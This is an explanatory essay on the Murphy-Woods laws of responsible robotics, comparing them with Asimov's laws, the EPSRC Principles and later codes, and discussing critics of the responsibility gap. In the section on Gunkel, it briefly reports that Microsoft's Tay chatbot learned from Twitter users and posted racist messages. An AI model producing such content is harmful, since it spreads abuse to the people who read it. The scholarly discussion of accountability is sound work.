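# Reception and Criticism of the Murphy-Woods Laws of Responsible Robotics

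## What Murphy and Woods proposed in 2009, and why

The Murphy-Woods laws are three rules for the design and use of robots. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University who studies how automation fails, published them as "the three laws of responsible robotics" in the July/August 2009 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They proposed the laws as an alternative to the best-known rules in the field, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which make the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods assigned that responsibility mainly to the people who deploy the robot.

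### Asimov's laws and the objections to them

Asimov worked out his laws in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, as the technology consultant Roger Clarke recounted in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders, unless that would break the first law. It must also protect its own existence, unless that would conflict with either of the other two. In the stories, engineers build the laws into the robot's brain, and the plots grow out of cases where the laws give no clear answer or a bad one. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because the speaker had human strength in mind. Clarke treated the laws as primarily a literary device, and Murphy and Woods agree. They were bothered that journalists, philosophers and some engineers had begun to discuss real machines in these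 terms.

Murphy and Woods point out that a robot cannot avoid injuring people if it cannot tell where they are. In 2009 commercial face-recognition systems still gave disappointing results even when the subject stood still, and many robots that supposedly recognised humans were only tracking heat or motion. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the blog of her rescue-robotics centre, Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met Asimov's first law because it could avoid people. The robot was avoiding heat sources, "and people happen to be warm". Armies were also arming robots by then, which made a rule against injuring humans seem out of date even though no one could yet implement it. But the biggest problem, for Murphy and Woods, is that Asimov's first law makes the robot "the responsible safety agent", when in law a robot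 is a product and its owner or manufacturer is responsible for what it does.

Asimov's second law requires robots to obey people, which is difficult if they cannot understand them. Computers in 2009 could turn speech into words with some consistency and handle well-structured tasks, but they could not manage open-ended conversation. People also give directions by gesture, posture and facial expression, and practised teams use their own shorthand. Murphy and Woods do think the second law contains an idea worth keeping, that a robot should take notice of the people around it. They ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor has done enough if it merely avoids hitting someone, or whether it should acknowledge the person with an "excuse me" or a nod of its camera.

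On self-protection, by contrast, Murphy and Woods complain that engineers knew how to build it but often hadn't. Since the 1960s engineers had had "guarded motion", software that lets a person drive a robot but blocks dangerous moves, such as those that would cause a collision, unless the person explicitly orders them. Even the cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner detects stairs. Yet the makers of many expensive robots left such protection out, perhaps because the extra sensors cost money and customers were far too confident that nothing would go wrong. Designers of bomb-disposal and military robots left all safety matters to a remote operator, which Murphy and Woods compare to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. The operator works through a poor interface with a time delay and may be exhausted.

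### Two arguments that age differently

Murphy and Woods make two separate arguments in these objections and move freely between them. The first is that the robots of 2009 could not see, understand or judge well enough to follow Asimov's laws. The second is that when a robot does harm, people will want to hold a person accountable, however capable the robot was.

The feasibility argument against Asimov's laws was sound when Murphy and Woods made it but has weakened since. They wrote that machine participation in open-ended conversation "remains elusive", but machines now hold such conversations with ordinary users every day. A critic can no longer dismiss the laws just by pointing to the state of the technology. Still, better perception and language do not by themselves make the laws workable, since Asimov's fictional robots see and hear perfectly well and still go wrong.

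The accountability argument starts with the people affected by an accident, who ask what caused it. Murphy and Woods expect them to treat the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it in time. The argument treats accountability as a cycle between people, in which a person acts knowing that others may demand an explanation, others sometimes do, and a poor explanation has consequences. A robot would have to take part in that cycle itself to count as a moral agent, and better sensors would not be enough. Murphy and Woods also observe that manufacturers still commonly blame accidents on human error, even when the system was running on its own.

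Murphy and Woods allow that ordinary product liability might not apply if robots had a legal status something like that of corporations, so part of their argument could cease to hold. Moral reasoning in machines could also be useful even if, as they argue, it would not relieve the makers of responsibility.

Murphy and Woods took the terms *functional morality* and *operational morality* from *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book about building moral decision-making into computers and robots. Murphy and Woods write that Asimov's laws rest on functional morality, the assumption that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions itself. They say the laws neglect operational morality, which is the link between what a robot does and the choices of the people who invent, commission, deploy and handle it.

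Murphy and Woods changed the meaning of the terms somewhat when they borrowed them. In a later talk, Wallach describes operational morality as the situation in which designers know roughly where a system will operate and can program its responses in advance. Functional morality applies when the setting is too open for that and the system has to make explicit moral decisions. Full moral agency is a still more distant stage. A machine can therefore outgrow operational morality in Wallach's sense. For Murphy and Woods, operational morality is a relation between a machine and its people, and it persists "no matter how far the autonomy of robots ultimately advances". They do not want robots kept simple, though a reader who knows the terms from Wallach could easily think so.

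Machine ethics, the project behind the book, also had a better case than Murphy and Woods's essay suggests. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, published in the same magazine, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) had argued that hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine and that often none of them can predict what it will do in a new situation. A machine that does harm unknowingly may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but this does little to protect the victim. They concluded that the machine itself should be able to recognise harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly. Their proposal is meant to prevent harm that no designer foresaw, while Murphy and Woods mostly ask who is responsible for the harm, so one can accept both positions. Allen and colleagues even agreed that if such machines turned out to have clear limits, humans should intervene more in the machines'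 decisions.

### The alternative laws

Under the first Murphy-Woods law, a human may not deploy a robot unless the "human–robot work system" meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". The standard covers both the machine and the people who work with it, so as worded, a well-made robot with an untrained crew would fail. Murphy and Woods hold up medical device makers as a model because those makers test how a surgical robot senses pressure on the scalpel and study how it might fail and what would follow. They criticize researchers who build mobile robots, saying that some groups would rather ask forgiveness than permission.

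The example is "No Hands Across America", a 1995 trip in which two Carnegie Mellon University researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself. Murphy and Woods write that the team neglected to get all the permissions it needed for a drive from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles, and that it was "stopped in Kansas". These details are doubtful. In Crowe and Jochem's *Back to the Future* (2015), Todd Jochem, one of the two researchers, recalls that a Kansas state trooper pulled over a *Business Week* writer who was covering the trip, while the van sped by. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), the tour officially ended in San Diego, after the van had steered itself for 2,800 of 2,850 miles, and the team went on to Los Angeles afterwards. The van was also not fully self-driving, since the researchers handled the throttle and brake, according to the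 project page, Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*. Still, the broader complaint about safety culture stands, as Jochem remembers that the team got approval "(I think)" from the university's trustees and does not mention state permits.

In practice, the first law involves fairly mundane measures. Robots should carry black boxes so that investigators and developers can trace what the machine was doing when something went wrong. Developers should have a formal safety plan and checklists for contingencies, which need not be long. A robot that loses its radio signal should return home, and one that loses its satellite position should stop, though neither behavior was yet standard. Murphy and Woods suggest that developers imagine a group of experts writing up their robot after an accident, and ask themselves what the experts would conclude about their professionalism.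 They also reject the common excuse that a particular disturbance could not be predicted, because designers know that disturbances will come and can design for them. This is the closest they come to answering the problem of unpredictable machines that Allen and colleagues had raised.

The second law replaces obedience with responsiveness, requiring a robot to respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles". Asimov assumed a hierarchy in which everything a person says to a robot is an order. Murphy and Woods want the response to depend on who is speaking and in what capacity. A robot might ignore a hacker, or politely ask someone who gives an order beyond their authority to have a superior confirm it. A police robot might warn a person who interferes with it. The form of the response should also vary, with ordinary speech for casual encounters and signals such as body position for trained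 teams. Responsiveness does not require full autonomy, and even a robot that can only follow a fixed route will meet people along the way.

Murphy and Woods maintain that their laws are more feasible than Asimov's with the technology of the day, but this claim fits the first law much better than the second, on responsiveness. To ignore a hacker, a robot has to work out who the hacker is, and a few pages earlier Murphy and Woods had said that robots could not reliably recognise a human being. They admit that responsiveness needs "a significant research effort", particularly on how robots can identify people's roles.

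The third law requires a robot to have enough "situated autonomy", meaning independence suited to its circumstances, to protect itself, as long as this protection "provides smooth transfer of control to other agents" and is consistent with the other two laws. Woods gave an example in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), a press release about the essay. A robot should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to, and in that case control has to pass smoothly from the robot to the appropriate human. The release omitted "to other agents" from the law, so the wording no longer explicitly allows a handover to another machine, and later lists repeat this version.

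*Transfer of control* matters because people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have not been following. Human factors specialists had studied this problem for decades, notably in handovers between autopilot and pilot. Murphy and Woods consider it an ethical failure for a designer to ignore this work. Designers should identify in advance which kinds of situation call for a handover and specify how it will happen, including cases where a person takes over early because the robot is about to reach its limits.

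Murphy and Woods accept that sometimes the person should not get control at all, so their laws do not require a human to be in control at every moment. Some aircraft software, for example, keeps the plane within safe limits of flight, and where reaction times are very short the pilot may be unable to override it. Murphy and Woods expect designers to work out when the robot has better information or is more capable than the human, for instance because of a signal delay. People remain responsible even when the machine cannot be overridden, but much of that responsibility then falls on whoever designed the division of authority, since the pilot could not have acted otherwise.

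### Why three laws

The first of the three laws has a human as its subject, but the other two begin "A robot must", and the third leaves out the designer who is supposed to give the robot its autonomy. This wording is awkward for two critics of robot-centred ethics. It later led IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) to charge that their laws also assume a robot can make moral decisions. The British EPSRC Principles of 2010 avoided the problem by addressing people throughout. Murphy and Woods are clearer in their commentary on the laws, where they say that designers must build responsiveness into the robot and plan for transfers of control.

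Murphy described how the laws were drafted in a blog post dated 3 August 2009. Woods had texted her to stop what she was doing and read *Moral Machines*, because the book had so annoyed him. She ordered it, lost patience with Asimov's laws as a "gold standard for robot ethics", and drafted her alternatives one Saturday morning. Stanford researchers Leila Takayama and Victoria Groom suggested improvements and included the draft in a workshop. Woods then contributed examples of how automation fails and, by Murphy's account, "way better prose".

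Murphy's irritation also came from her fieldwork with rescue robots, where she had found that poor locomotion and sensing mattered less than the mismatch between the robots and what people could cope with mentally at a disaster site. She was also a little unfair to the book, at least about Asimov. She credits it with a strong but "unintentional" argument that a manufacturer who followed his laws would get sued. But in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, an article from the same year, Wallach deliberately argues that Asimov's stories show the limits of any rule-based morality.

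Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's, "sticking with literary convention to make a point", but she agrees with Woods that "if you really want laws, it'd be better to start over." This large concession is a reason to give the essay's arguments more weight than the exact phrasing of the laws. The essay's stated aims are to stimulate debate about accountability and to steer research. Woods told his university's press office that the new laws were "a little more boring" than the old ones.

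Murphy reported that the "hate mail" started as soon as the essay was in print. Those she had criticised responded more calmly. *Beyond Asimov* (2009), posted on 19 August on the blog Moral Machines, which has the same name as the book, told readers where to find the essay and reproduced parts of its conclusion without rebuttal.

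## The EPSRC Principles and other rules for people, from 2010

A little over a year after Murphy and Woods published their essay, a British group also set out to replace Asimov's laws. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited roboticists, lawyers, philosophers, artists and people from industry to a retreat in September 2010. The group drafted the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, five rules that are all addressed to people who design, sell and use robots.

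### How the principles came about

The councils do not seem to have wanted a code. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the organisers asked for no document, and that the academics wrote one because they wanted something to show for their time. Officials worried that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted reassuring messages about safety. The participants were more concerned that people are eager to see robots as more than machines. A company or government could exploit this confusion by presenting the robot as the responsible party.

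Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer who blogs as Pangloss, wrote the first draft, as she recounts in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010). The roboticist Alan Winfield persuaded her that laws were needed for the people who make and use robots rather than for the robots, and she then wrote three on the back of an envelope. A smaller group that included Winfield and Bryson later added two more, on transparency and on identifying who is responsible.

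The EPSRC put the principles online in 2011. Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, called them a first draft and a "negotiated compromise", and invited criticism. The journal *Connection Science* did not formally publish them until six years later, with only minor corrections, as Boden, Bryson and colleagues' *Principles of robotics* (2017). By then, BS 8611, a British Standard on the ethical design of robots, had already incorporated them.

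### The five principles and the seven messages

Each principle comes in a "semi-legal" version and a simpler one for the public. According to Bryson, the drafters meant the first three to correct Asimov's laws, in order.

The first principle forbids people to design robots "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except for national security, whereas Asimov's first law forbids the robots themselves to harm people. Bryson writes that most of the drafters would have preferred no exception, but armies were already using armed robots, and the group feared that nobody would take a code seriously if it opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. Winfield said this was the part he was least happy with. The rule still keeps robots designed as weapons out of civilian life.

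The second principle replaces obedience to orders with obedience to the law. It states that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and that people should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and rights, including privacy, "as far as is practicable". Boden and colleagues give the example of a care robot that watches a patient around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The monitoring may be medically useful, but the designer has to weigh it against the patient's rights to privacy and to refuse treatment.

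Asimov's third law protects the robot, whereas the third principle protects people from badly made robots. It treats robots as products, whose makers should use processes that assure safety and security, as makers of toys and household appliances already do. Edwards's draft had allowed robots to "safeguard their integrity". The group removed a phrase about self-defence because it did not want anyone to arm a robot against thieves or vandals, for instance with a built-in taser. Murphy and Woods were thinking of hazards such as stairs and ledges when they required a robot to protect itself in their third law, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

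The fourth principle, which the group found the hardest to phrase, concerns deception. A robot toy may comfort someone who cannot keep a pet, but once the owner is attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs and charge the owner to meet them. The principle therefore forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users to exploit them. A robot may give an impression of intelligence, as long as people can find out what it really is.

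Under the fifth principle, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but not for each dog or cat, and the drafters thought robots should be treated like cars. They suggested a licence register or a searchable online record. Either would give an injured person somewhere to start, though it would not settle who was at fault, since a designer and a user might share the blame. The commentary adds that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame". Edwards had been less certain in her blog post, where she asked whether a manufacturer could be negligent if it could not reasonably foresee what a learning robot would do after a few months in use.

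The seven messages that accompany the principles are meant to encourage robotics researchers and companies to act responsibly and so win public trust. The group wanted roboticists to show commitment to "the best possible standards of practice", take public fears seriously, and work with experts in law, social science and the arts. It also wanted them to consider the limits of openness, for example when amateur hackers can obtain the software that runs a robot, and to contact journalists who publish false claims. The message that "bad practice hurts us all" is very close to Murphy and Woods's warning that one accident could end a whole branch of research.

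### How the two codes compare

Despite these similarities, there is no evidence that Murphy and Woods influenced the British group. Boden and colleagues do not cite them, but their reference list has only six entries, one of them a Wikipedia article, so the omission proves little. Edwards does not mention them either in a post she wrote within days of the retreat, and she credits Winfield with the idea of laws for roboticists. Both groups started from Asimov and were tired of the same kind of press coverage, so they could easily have arrived at similar rules independently.

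| | Murphy-Woods laws (2009) | EPSRC Principles (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | People who deploy robots in the first law; "a robot" in the other two, though the commentary gives the work to designers | People who design, sell and use robots |
| Duty before deployment | The robot and the people who work with it must together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics | Makers use processes that assure safety and security; design and operation comply with the law as far as practicable |
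| Naming a responsible person | No rule | It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible |
| Weapons | No rule | No robots designed mainly to kill or harm, except for national security |
| Deception | No rule | No deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users |
| Response by role | The robot responds to people as their roles require | No rule |
| Transfer of control | The robot protects itself and hands over control smoothly | No rule |

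Murphy and Woods base much of their case on accountability, so their lack of a rule on naming a responsible person is awkward. Investigators could learn what a robot did from the black boxes the pair propose, but they would need something like the British register to find out whose it was.

The EPSRC Principles mention off-switches and owners who supervise a user, but not how a person should take over from a machine in the middle of a task. The omission probably comes from treating robots like any other product, since products such as toasters don't need anyone to take over from them. But for the remotely operated robots that Murphy worked with, a bad handover was one of the more likely causes of failure.

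### A robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to deliver medicines. It loses its wireless link in a corridor and stops, and a passer-by orders it to move.

Under Asimov's laws, the robot has to obey any passer-by who orders it to move, unless moving would injure someone. It might have to move even without an order if it is blocking a patient who needs urgent care, since the first law also covers harm through inaction. A thief could order the robot into a side room, and it would have to go unless it worked out that a patient would suffer from the missing dose. The lost link hardly matters, because Asimov's robots have their brains on board.

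Murphy and Woods would start months earlier. Wireless links fail, so their first law would require the hospital to make sure, before deployment, that someone had decided what the robot does when that happens and that the staff knew. They suggest that a robot that loses its signal should return home, which might be a bad idea in a crowded corridor.

Under their second law, the robot's response depends on who is speaking. It might apologise to a visitor and pull over to the wall, while a nurse on the way to an emergency could send it wherever she liked. If the robot identifies staff by checking their badges against a hospital database, it would struggle to tell the two apart, because it has just lost its connection to that database. The third law requires enough onboard autonomy to pull over safely and a smooth handover of control. Since the remote operator is cut off, control would have to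 go to somebody nearby, and the designers should have worked out beforehand who that could be.

The EPSRC Principles offer less guidance at that moment, because none of the five helps a designer decide whether the robot should move. Under them, the manufacturer should have made the robot safe and secure, which presumably includes some protection against strangers trying to take charge of it. If the robot has a camera, the hospital should respect the privacy of the people it films. A label or an online record would let the passer-by find and call whoever is responsible for the robot, and if the robot held up an emergency team, the patient's family would know where to complain.

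### Critics and defenders

In April 2016 the AISB, a British society for AI research, held a workshop in Sheffield to reassess the principles. The organisers asked for commentaries on whether the principles were correct, broad enough and useful, and accepted all fourteen they received. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that participants then voted on fourteen amendments and other proposals. They adopted nine, though the breakdown of the votes accounts for only seven. They also agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended. Boden and colleagues nevertheless left the text unchanged because they wanted to put the original formally on record.

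The philosopher Vincent Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, agreed with the general direction of the principles but objected that they mix law with ethics. An action can be legal without being ethical, and vice versa. If a code presents a legal obligation as something people "should" do, readers may think it is optional when they risk punishment for ignoring it. A code that mostly repeats the law also leaves out ethical demands that go beyond it.

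Müller found examples in all five principles. The one on weapons roughly restates European law, which reserves weapons of war for the state. The phrase "as far as is practicable" is odd, since people normally cannot plead that obeying the law was impracticable. Some robots are not products in the legal sense because nobody sells them. Financial deception in selling a product is already illegal, but passing off a robot as a living being is not. The responsible person may well be a company, and the manufacturer, seller and user can all be liable at once.

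Edwards had conceded much of this in 2010. When a reader of her blog asked whether existing law was already enough, she replied that her three laws contained nothing new, although the two later additions did, "a little". She wanted a blueprint for designers and users and, above all, something to reassure the public. Bryson similarly argued at the workshop that the drafters meant to communicate that responsibility for a robot is no different from responsibility for any other manufactured object, and that existing law should therefore be adequate. Repeating the law was part of their purpose. This is a fair answer to the charge of redundancy, but it doesn't help readers who can't tell which parts are binding.

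Bryson also argued that policy should be hard to change, and that only an equally large investment by government and experts would justify replacing the principles. This argument is weaker, because the investment behind a rule does not make it right. She has since become less attached to the British text. In a note added in 2023, she called the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the best available, though she maintained that the British group had the same five ideas first.

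Müller wrote only about the British principles, but half of his criticism also applies to the first Murphy-Woods law, which combines law and ethics in much the way he objected to. A developer reading this law cannot tell which of its requirements a court would enforce. The other half of his criticism does not apply, because Murphy and Woods state that meeting the legal minimum is not enough.

The law's demand for the "highest" standards also creates a problem that the British drafters avoided. Standards differ between countries and professions, and Murphy and Woods do not explain how to rank them. In a young field the highest existing standard may be quite low, which is presumably why they recommend borrowing from aerospace, medicine and the chemical industry. Read literally, the law also makes no allowance for urgency. A rescue team could not use a half-tested robot even if people were trapped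 under a building. Murphy is unlikely to have wanted that, given her own work on rescue robots, so the sensible reading is the highest standard that suits the situation, which is closer to the British phrase "as far as is practicable" than the law's literal wording is.

The first law holds up better against another critic, the philosopher Paula Boddington (2017). In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, she describes a hospital robot that helps patients drink and never spills, scalds or gives anyone too much. Because it works so well, some patients start to wet the bed and staff fit catheters, which can lead to lasting incontinence. Others fall on the way to the toilet, so the ward has become more dangerous even though the product is safe. The first Murphy-Woods law covers the staff as well as the machine, so it at least gives developers a reason to look beyond the product. Boddington also wants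 robots to respect the local norms of the place where they work, and she warns that replacing a person with a machine moves that person's responsibilities to others or drops them. A human porter might have noticed a patient in trouble, and neither code requires anyone to check who will do that once the porter is gone.

Others criticized how the principles conceive of robots. Aurora Voiculescu objected in *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the drafters do not clearly define a robot, and neither do Murphy and Woods. The psychologist Tony Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, thought the drafters had wrongly generalized from what most robots are today to what all robots must be. He saw no reason why machine intelligence should stop below the human level, and he doubted that people would treat robots as tools even if designers made it obvious that they were machines.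 In a 1944 experiment, people attributed intentions to moving triangles in a cartoon. Prescott's criticism applies less to Murphy and Woods, because their second law gives the robot a place among people's social roles.

The rule on deception is also still disputed. Tom Sorell, one of the drafters, and Heather Draper re-examined three of the principles in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017) and tried to resolve conflicts between them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) found that researchers still disagreed about what counts as deception by a robot and whether it is always wrong.

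### From robots to algorithms

Other rules for people from this period covered software as well as robots. The computer ethicist Keith Miller led a group that published five rules in 2011 under the title *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*. Under these rules, the people who design, develop, deploy or knowingly use an artifact share moral responsibility for its foreseeable effects, and no one's responsibility shrinks just because more people are involved. This is a useful addition to Murphy and Woods, who assign responsibility to "human groups" without explaining how the members share it. Miller's group also asks for a reasonable effort to understand the artifact's social setting, which is easier to meet than the "highest" standards Murphy and Woods require.

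In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed three laws for the operators of algorithms. Operators owe good faith to their own customers, much as doctors and lawyers do. They also have duties to the general public, and in particular must not push the harms of their automated decisions onto other people, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Balkin's laws protect people who never meet the machine, such as a loan applicant turned down by an algorithm, whereas Murphy and Woods wrote mainly about people who share a space or a task with a robot. Frank Pasquale, another law professor, proposed a fourth law, under which a robot must always indicate who created, controls or owns it. This law is slightly stronger than the fifth EPSRC principle, which it otherwise matches.

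By the late 2010s there were so many codes that people began to make lists of them. Winfield's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (Robohub, 2019) lists about two dozen, with the Murphy-Woods laws second, after Asimov's. He presents them all "without critique", so the list helped to keep the laws in circulation but did not test them. Two of the later entries contain rules that resemble the laws. A trade union federation asked for an "ethical black box" in AI systems, much like the recorder that Murphy and Woods wanted in every robot. Microsoft's 2018 guidelines for chatbots require a "seamless hand-off to a human" when a conversation goes beyond the bot's competence, which resembles the transfer of control that the third law requires of robots. Winfield does not draw either connection, and nothing in the list suggests that the later authors had read Murphy and Woods.

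Andra Keay, who runs the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, sets out her own laws in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023). They closely follow the EPSRC Principles in saying that robots should not kill, should obey the law, and should be good products, truthful and identifiable. She adds practical proposals, including a registry with licence plates for robots. She recommends Murphy and Woods's essay for its analysis and describes their laws as similar to hers. The similarity is slight, since she has no law on responding to people according to their roles or on transferring control, and they have none on truthfulness or identification. Keay dismisses most codes as "ethical hand wringing" because their writers do not work out who would be responsible or how to make progress, but she does not apply this test to the Murphy-Woods laws. They would do reasonably well on progress,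 with their checklists, recorders and research agenda, but badly on responsibility, since the first law names only "a human".

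## Objections from robot ethicists and AI safety writers, 2009 to 2020

Few critics have addressed the Murphy-Woods laws by name. The most direct objection came from Neil McBride and Robert Hoffman, who argued in their 2016 article *Bridging the Ethical Gap* that the laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions. Hoffman co-edited the magazine column that had published the Murphy-Woods essay. In a post for CRASAR, Murphy recalled that Hoffman saw a chance to start "a more informed discussion" and that the essay went to print after a rapid edit.

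### Do the laws need a moral robot?

According to the IEEE Computer Society's summary of the article, the decisions rest on "the interdependence of human and machine", so crediting them to the robot alone is a mistake.

The objection that the laws assign duties to robots is weak against the third law, which states that a robot "must be endowed with" enough autonomy to protect itself. A robot cannot endow itself with anything, so the duty falls on whoever builds it. The second law is more open to the objection because its wording says that the robot must respond. But Murphy and Woods explain it as a requirement that "robots must be built so that the interaction fits" people's roles, which again makes this the designers' job. They are also unlikely to have made an assumption they had just criticised in Asimov. The Ohio State University press release described the laws as putting responsibility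 "back on humans" and added that people were far from being able to teach robots a moral code.

This reply settles who has the duty, but not what the robot must be able to do. Suppose a police robot is guarding a cordon and a bystander orders it to let an injured man through. The bystander has no authority over the robot, so a response based only on roles would be a polite refusal, and the man might die. A designer who foresaw the situation could program an answer in advance. If nobody foresaw it, the robot has to weigh the order itself or find a person who can. In places too unpredictable to script, the second law seems to require something close to functional morality, unless a human is always within reach. Murphy and Woods partly acknowledge this when they call it ironic that their laws require robots to be "more capable agents".

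McBride and Hoffman's point about interdependence is close to the view of Murphy and Woods, who judge the human and the robot as one work system. The objection applies mainly to the robot-centred phrasing that Murphy had kept for symmetry with Asimov.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised a more serious problem before the laws were published. His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004), which Murphy and Woods do not cite, challenges their expectation that people can always trace a robot's accident to a human at fault.

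Matthias starts from the idea that it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do, either in a manual or by relying on common knowledge. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

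Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because their rules keep changing after they leave the factory. A programmer can inspect a conventional program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and Matthias wrote that people could only infer its knowledge by testing it. Some machines also learn by trial and error where they work. They have to make mistakes to improve, so even a perfect programmer could not remove all the errors. The operator, meanwhile, did not give the command that caused the harm.

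One of his examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its walk and learns that galloping saves battery power. While galloping around the apartment, it injures a small child. Sony did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on.

Human supervision does not always help. Some machines have better information than their operators, and others work too fast or handle too many variables, such as a system that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. Matthias did not expect people to give up such machines, and he concluded that society would face more and more cases in which nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

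Murphy and Woods reject the step in this argument that treats unpredictability as an excuse. Sony could not have predicted the gallop, but it could have predicted that a robot dog that experiments with its gait would sometimes go too fast near a child. Guarded motion, the protective software that Murphy and Woods recommend, can enforce a speed limit whatever the dog learns. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for Murphy and Woods, because their first law concerns the decision to deploy the machine, not each of its movements.

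Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer is harder to resolve under the Murphy-Woods laws. The developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise false alarms, and they intended it for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Some healthy people will be told they have cancer even if everyone involved has done excellent work. Murphy and Woods would still assign responsibility to the "human groups" with a stake in the machine, but it is hard to see what those people did wrong. Matthias points out that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, which would at least compensate the patient. Under the Murphy-Woods laws, the responsibility gap is therefore much narrower than Matthias thought, but it still exists.

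### Tools, moral machines or shared responsibility

David Gunkel's *Mind the gap* (2017) discusses two real examples of the responsibility gap from 2016. One is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol even though its creators had "no idea what moves it will come up with". The other is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft first blamed the users, then apologised for not anticipating what they would do. Gunkel found the apology unsatisfying because the company did not take responsibility for the messages. Under the first Murphy-Woods law, though, Microsoft had admitted the most important fault, which was releasing a machine that learned from strangers without preparing for malicious ones.

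Gunkel does not cite Murphy and Woods, although his paper's subtitle contains the phrase "responsible robotics". He considers three responses to the responsibility gap and finds drawbacks in each.

One position Gunkel considers is that robots are tools and that people are responsible for whatever their robots do. Bryson had defended this view in the essay "Robots Should Be Slaves". It fits existing liability law and stops people from blaming their machines. Gunkel worries that it could make companies too cautious about machines that learn, though he admits that such caution might be good, as it is in testing medicines. He also doubts that people can keep thinking of robots as tools. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their units' robots names and battlefield promotions, and some risked their lives to protect them.

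Another option is machine ethics, the project of Wallach and Allen. Its supporters include Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who suggested that computers might follow an ethical theory better than most humans, because humans are inconsistent and struggle with complicated decisions. Gunkel's main worry is that a machine could follow moral rules without understanding why they matter. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compared such a machine to a psychopath who behaves well enough to pass as normal.

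The remaining option is to share responsibility across a network of people and machines. This reflects how complex systems work, but it lets everyone blame somebody else. Low-level defendants at Nuremberg blamed their superiors, and after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, senior American officials blamed their subordinates. After the financial crisis of 2008, responsibility was so dispersed that nobody could tell who had caused the collapse.

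On blame, the Murphy-Woods laws fit the tool view best. Murphy and Woods's account of how the work gets done is closer to the network view, with control moving back and forth between people and machines. They do not let responsibility pass to the machine along with control, so people cannot excuse themselves by blaming the machine. But the laws would not stop a hospital from blaming the manufacturer while the manufacturer blamed a nurse.

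Sebastian Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) gives the tool view further support, but only within a limit. Köhler accepts that a self-driving car is an agent in a modest sense, since it represents its surroundings and acts to reach a goal. Animals do this too, and people who use animals as instruments are still responsible for the results. Someone who sets a dog on a neighbour can't be excused because the dog has a mind of its own. However, Köhler's argument concerns supervised machines, which somebody can stop or take over. For the Murphy-Woods laws, this makes the transfer of control more important than it first appears, because without a working handover it is less clear that the person in charge is using the machine at all.

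*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) offers a broader defence by tracing a machine's rules back to whoever supplied them. A mousetrap deserves no praise or blame because its rules come entirely from humans. A learning program changes its own rules, but a human wrote the procedure for changing them, so humans keep the whole responsibility. This holds even for a machine that builds other machines unpredictably, because somebody chose to switch it on. The conclusion supports Murphy and Woods, but the argument does not really answer Matthias, who was asking who had control. The person who wrote AIBO's learning procedure might have had no more control over the gallop than the parents did. The paper also leaves open the possibility of a machine that rewrites the procedures that produced it.

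### Who decides to deploy?

Deborah Johnson, who wrote a leading textbook on computer ethics, and Merel Noorman discuss the Murphy-Woods laws directly and give a better answer to Matthias. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), they argue that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to release machines without knowing how they would behave or settling who would answer for them, not because the technology is complex. Engineers may be unable to predict each action of a learning machine, but they can judge whether it is reliable and safe enough for the job.

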